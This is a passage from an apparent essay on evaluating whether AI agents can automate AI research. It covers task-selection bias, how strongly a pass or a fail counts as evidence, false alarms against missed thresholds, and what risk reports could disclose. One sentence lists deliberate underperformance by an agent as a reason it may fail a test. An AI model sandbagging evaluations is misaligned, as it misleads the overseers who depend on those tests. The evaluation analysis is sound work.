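| First agent, filtered tasks: 0.70 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Later agent, all tasks: 0.75 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Later agent, filtered tasks: 0.93 | 15 | 2.4 |

The bias doesn't affect the conclusion about whether overall progress has doubled for the first agent, but it does for the later one, even though the bias has shrunk from 0.23 to 0.18. This is because a small error in the automated share causes a large error in the speed-up when little work remains unautomated.

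### Ruling a capability out or in

Easy, filtered tasks provide much better evidence that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. An agent that could do most AI research should be able to rerun a tidy experiment in 45 minutes, so an agent that fails probably cannot do most AI research. But many agents that can rerun the experiment would still be unable to choose a research direction.

Suppose 98% of agents that could automate AI research would pass such a test, but so would 60% of agents that could not. An evaluator who starts out 20% confident that an agent has the capability should lower that to about 1% if the agent fails, but raise it only to 29% if the agent passes.

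Anthropic's choice of what to test follows similar logic. Its threshold covers automated research in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI R&D, on the grounds that this field probably suits current AI systems and is easier to assess. If models can't automate research where they are strongest, they probably can't automate it elsewhere. Success in AI R&D would be weaker evidence about robotics, where someone also has to build and repair the machines.

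A company can also act before it has proof that a capability exists. After testing a model's cybersecurity skills, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. If a company acts whenever it cannot rule out a capability, a passed test can affect its decision even though the pass is weak evidence of the capability, because the company can no longer argue that the capability is absent.

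Failing a set of tasks is poor evidence that an AI system can't speed up research if the way the tasks were chosen excluded work that AI does well. Benchmark builders often drop tasks that current models already solve, and developers in METR's second trial withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save the most time. An agent might fail all 50 problems in a difficult test but still be able to run and analyse thousands of routine experiments without help, which could speed up research considerably.

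An agent may also fail because the answer key is wrong, because the agent had too little time or poor tools, or because it deliberately did badly. Google tries to avoid the second problem by testing models with suitable tools and enough computing power. It also looks at how much its models have accelerated its own research, since it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does.

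An agent's success on a set of tasks is strong evidence that it can do the wider work if the tasks are a random sample of that work, or if the filters removed only tasks that are easier for the agent. Repeated success at one kind of work, such as making training programs faster, is also strong evidence that the agent can do that kind of work, even if it can't do others.

The threshold also determines what a failure rules out. To replace all of Anthropic's researchers, models would have to do every necessary kind of research work, so reliably failing at one kind would rule this out. METR found that none of the evaluations designed by models were good enough for it to use. This is evidence against full replacement, although it comes from a few tasks. It is much weaker evidence against a doubling of progress, because people could keep designing evaluations while agents sped up everything else.

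### Which error costs more

Some critics worry more about false alarms. They can point to METR's first developer trial, in which AI slowed developers down even though agents were doing well on benchmarks, and to the finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed its tests. Chan and colleagues also consider it unclear how directly benchmark gains turn into productivity when people have to fit AI into their work.

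False alarms can do harm. Google expects its highest security level to slow innovation substantially. Anthropic argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Repeated false alarms could also make staff and governments slower to react to a real one.

However, the first response to an alarm need not take many resources. When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, the company investigates how close the model is to the dangerous level. If the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, Google may adjust the alert threshold. Anthropic's logs and alignment assessments would be useful even if its research had sped up by only 1.7 times.

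The opposing view is that lowering an estimate to correct for bias could delay precautions until it is too late. Mowshowitz emphasises that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that schedule, a company that spent six months building a more representative test might finish after making the decision the test was meant to inform. Chan and colleagues add that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because its results are harder to measure, so the tasks that benchmarks leave out may be the ones safety depends on most.

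People who hold this view can also argue that AI does not need to be good at messy work to cause rapid acceleration. Suppose half of the improvement in training methods comes from work that a program can score, such as making code faster and searching for better settings. If agents make this half advance five times as fast and have no effect on the rest, methods improve three times as fast. If computing contributes as much as methods did before the speedup, total progress is twice as fast.

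This calculation assumes that the two kinds of work contribute separately, whereas the 1 / (1 − a) formula assumes that every project needs both, so fast work has to wait for slow work. Much of the dispute is about which assumption is closer to the truth. A better optimiser can often go straight into the next training run, while a new research direction usually needs somebody to choose it, test it and interpret the results. Anthropic's experience is some evidence that the two kinds of work contribute separately, because METR judged that its models were improving about twice as fast while people still did some of the most important work. But METR measured improvement on well-specified tasks, where automated progress on checkable work would show up most.

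Whether correcting for bias should change a decision also depends on how much more harm a company does by missing a threshold it has crossed than by raising a false alarm. If a miss does R times as much harm, the company should act when the probability that it has crossed the threshold exceeds 1 / (1 + R). Suppose a correction lowers that probability from 60% to 20%. If the two errors are equally harmful, the company should act only above 50%, so the correction changes the decision. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the company should act above about 5%, so it should act with or without the correction.

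An upward bias makes a poor safety margin because nobody chose its size, which changes with each new agent and task set. The bias can also become negative, as it probably did in METR's second developer trial. A company would do better to publish its best estimate and then state how much extra caution it is applying.

### What a risk report could disclose

Organizations already publish some of the information readers need to judge their tests. Anthropic has to disclose each redaction in its risk reports and try to give a brief reason for it. According to The Decoder, METR has told readers that only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. A risk report could include similar information about task selection, which would fit in a small table for the first agent in the 1,000-task example.

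| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | All 1,000 research tasks that staff began in one year, counted equally |
| Selection counts | Clean short: 100 of 200; clean long: 20 of 200; messy short: 30 of 300; messy long: 0 of 300 |
| Never tested | Messy long tasks, 30% of the total |
| Success rate | 0.70 on the tested tasks; between 0.41 and 0.71 over the whole population, before sampling error |

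These counts would reveal little about a company's methods, although a breakdown by research topic might reveal more. Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive measurements only to auditors or key government officials. Anthropic's policy already lets outside reviewers see nearly unredacted reports and comment publicly on whether the reports contain enough information. Reviewers could check the counts against project records and confirm that nobody had left out a troublesome group of tasks.

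The bounds are useful because a decision may be the same across the whole range. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose a test of this for AI systems that make claims about people, such as job applicants. If the evidence supports only a range of values, they ask whether the proposed action would be justified throughout it. They would have an institution write a "Validity Case" that states its claim, the evidence and the limits of both. The institution would also state in advance what it will do if the evidence fails to support the claim, such as narrowing the use or collecting more data.

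For the first agent, a share between 0.41 and 0.71 implies overall progress of about 1.2 to 1.4 times the old rate, under the same assumptions as before. The company could therefore rule out a doubling without testing any messy long tasks. The later agent's share is between 0.60 and 0.90, which implies progress of 1.3 to 2.1 times the old rate. Whether progress has doubled then depends on how that agent would do on the untested tasks, so the company would have to test some of them or take precautions as if the threshold had been met.
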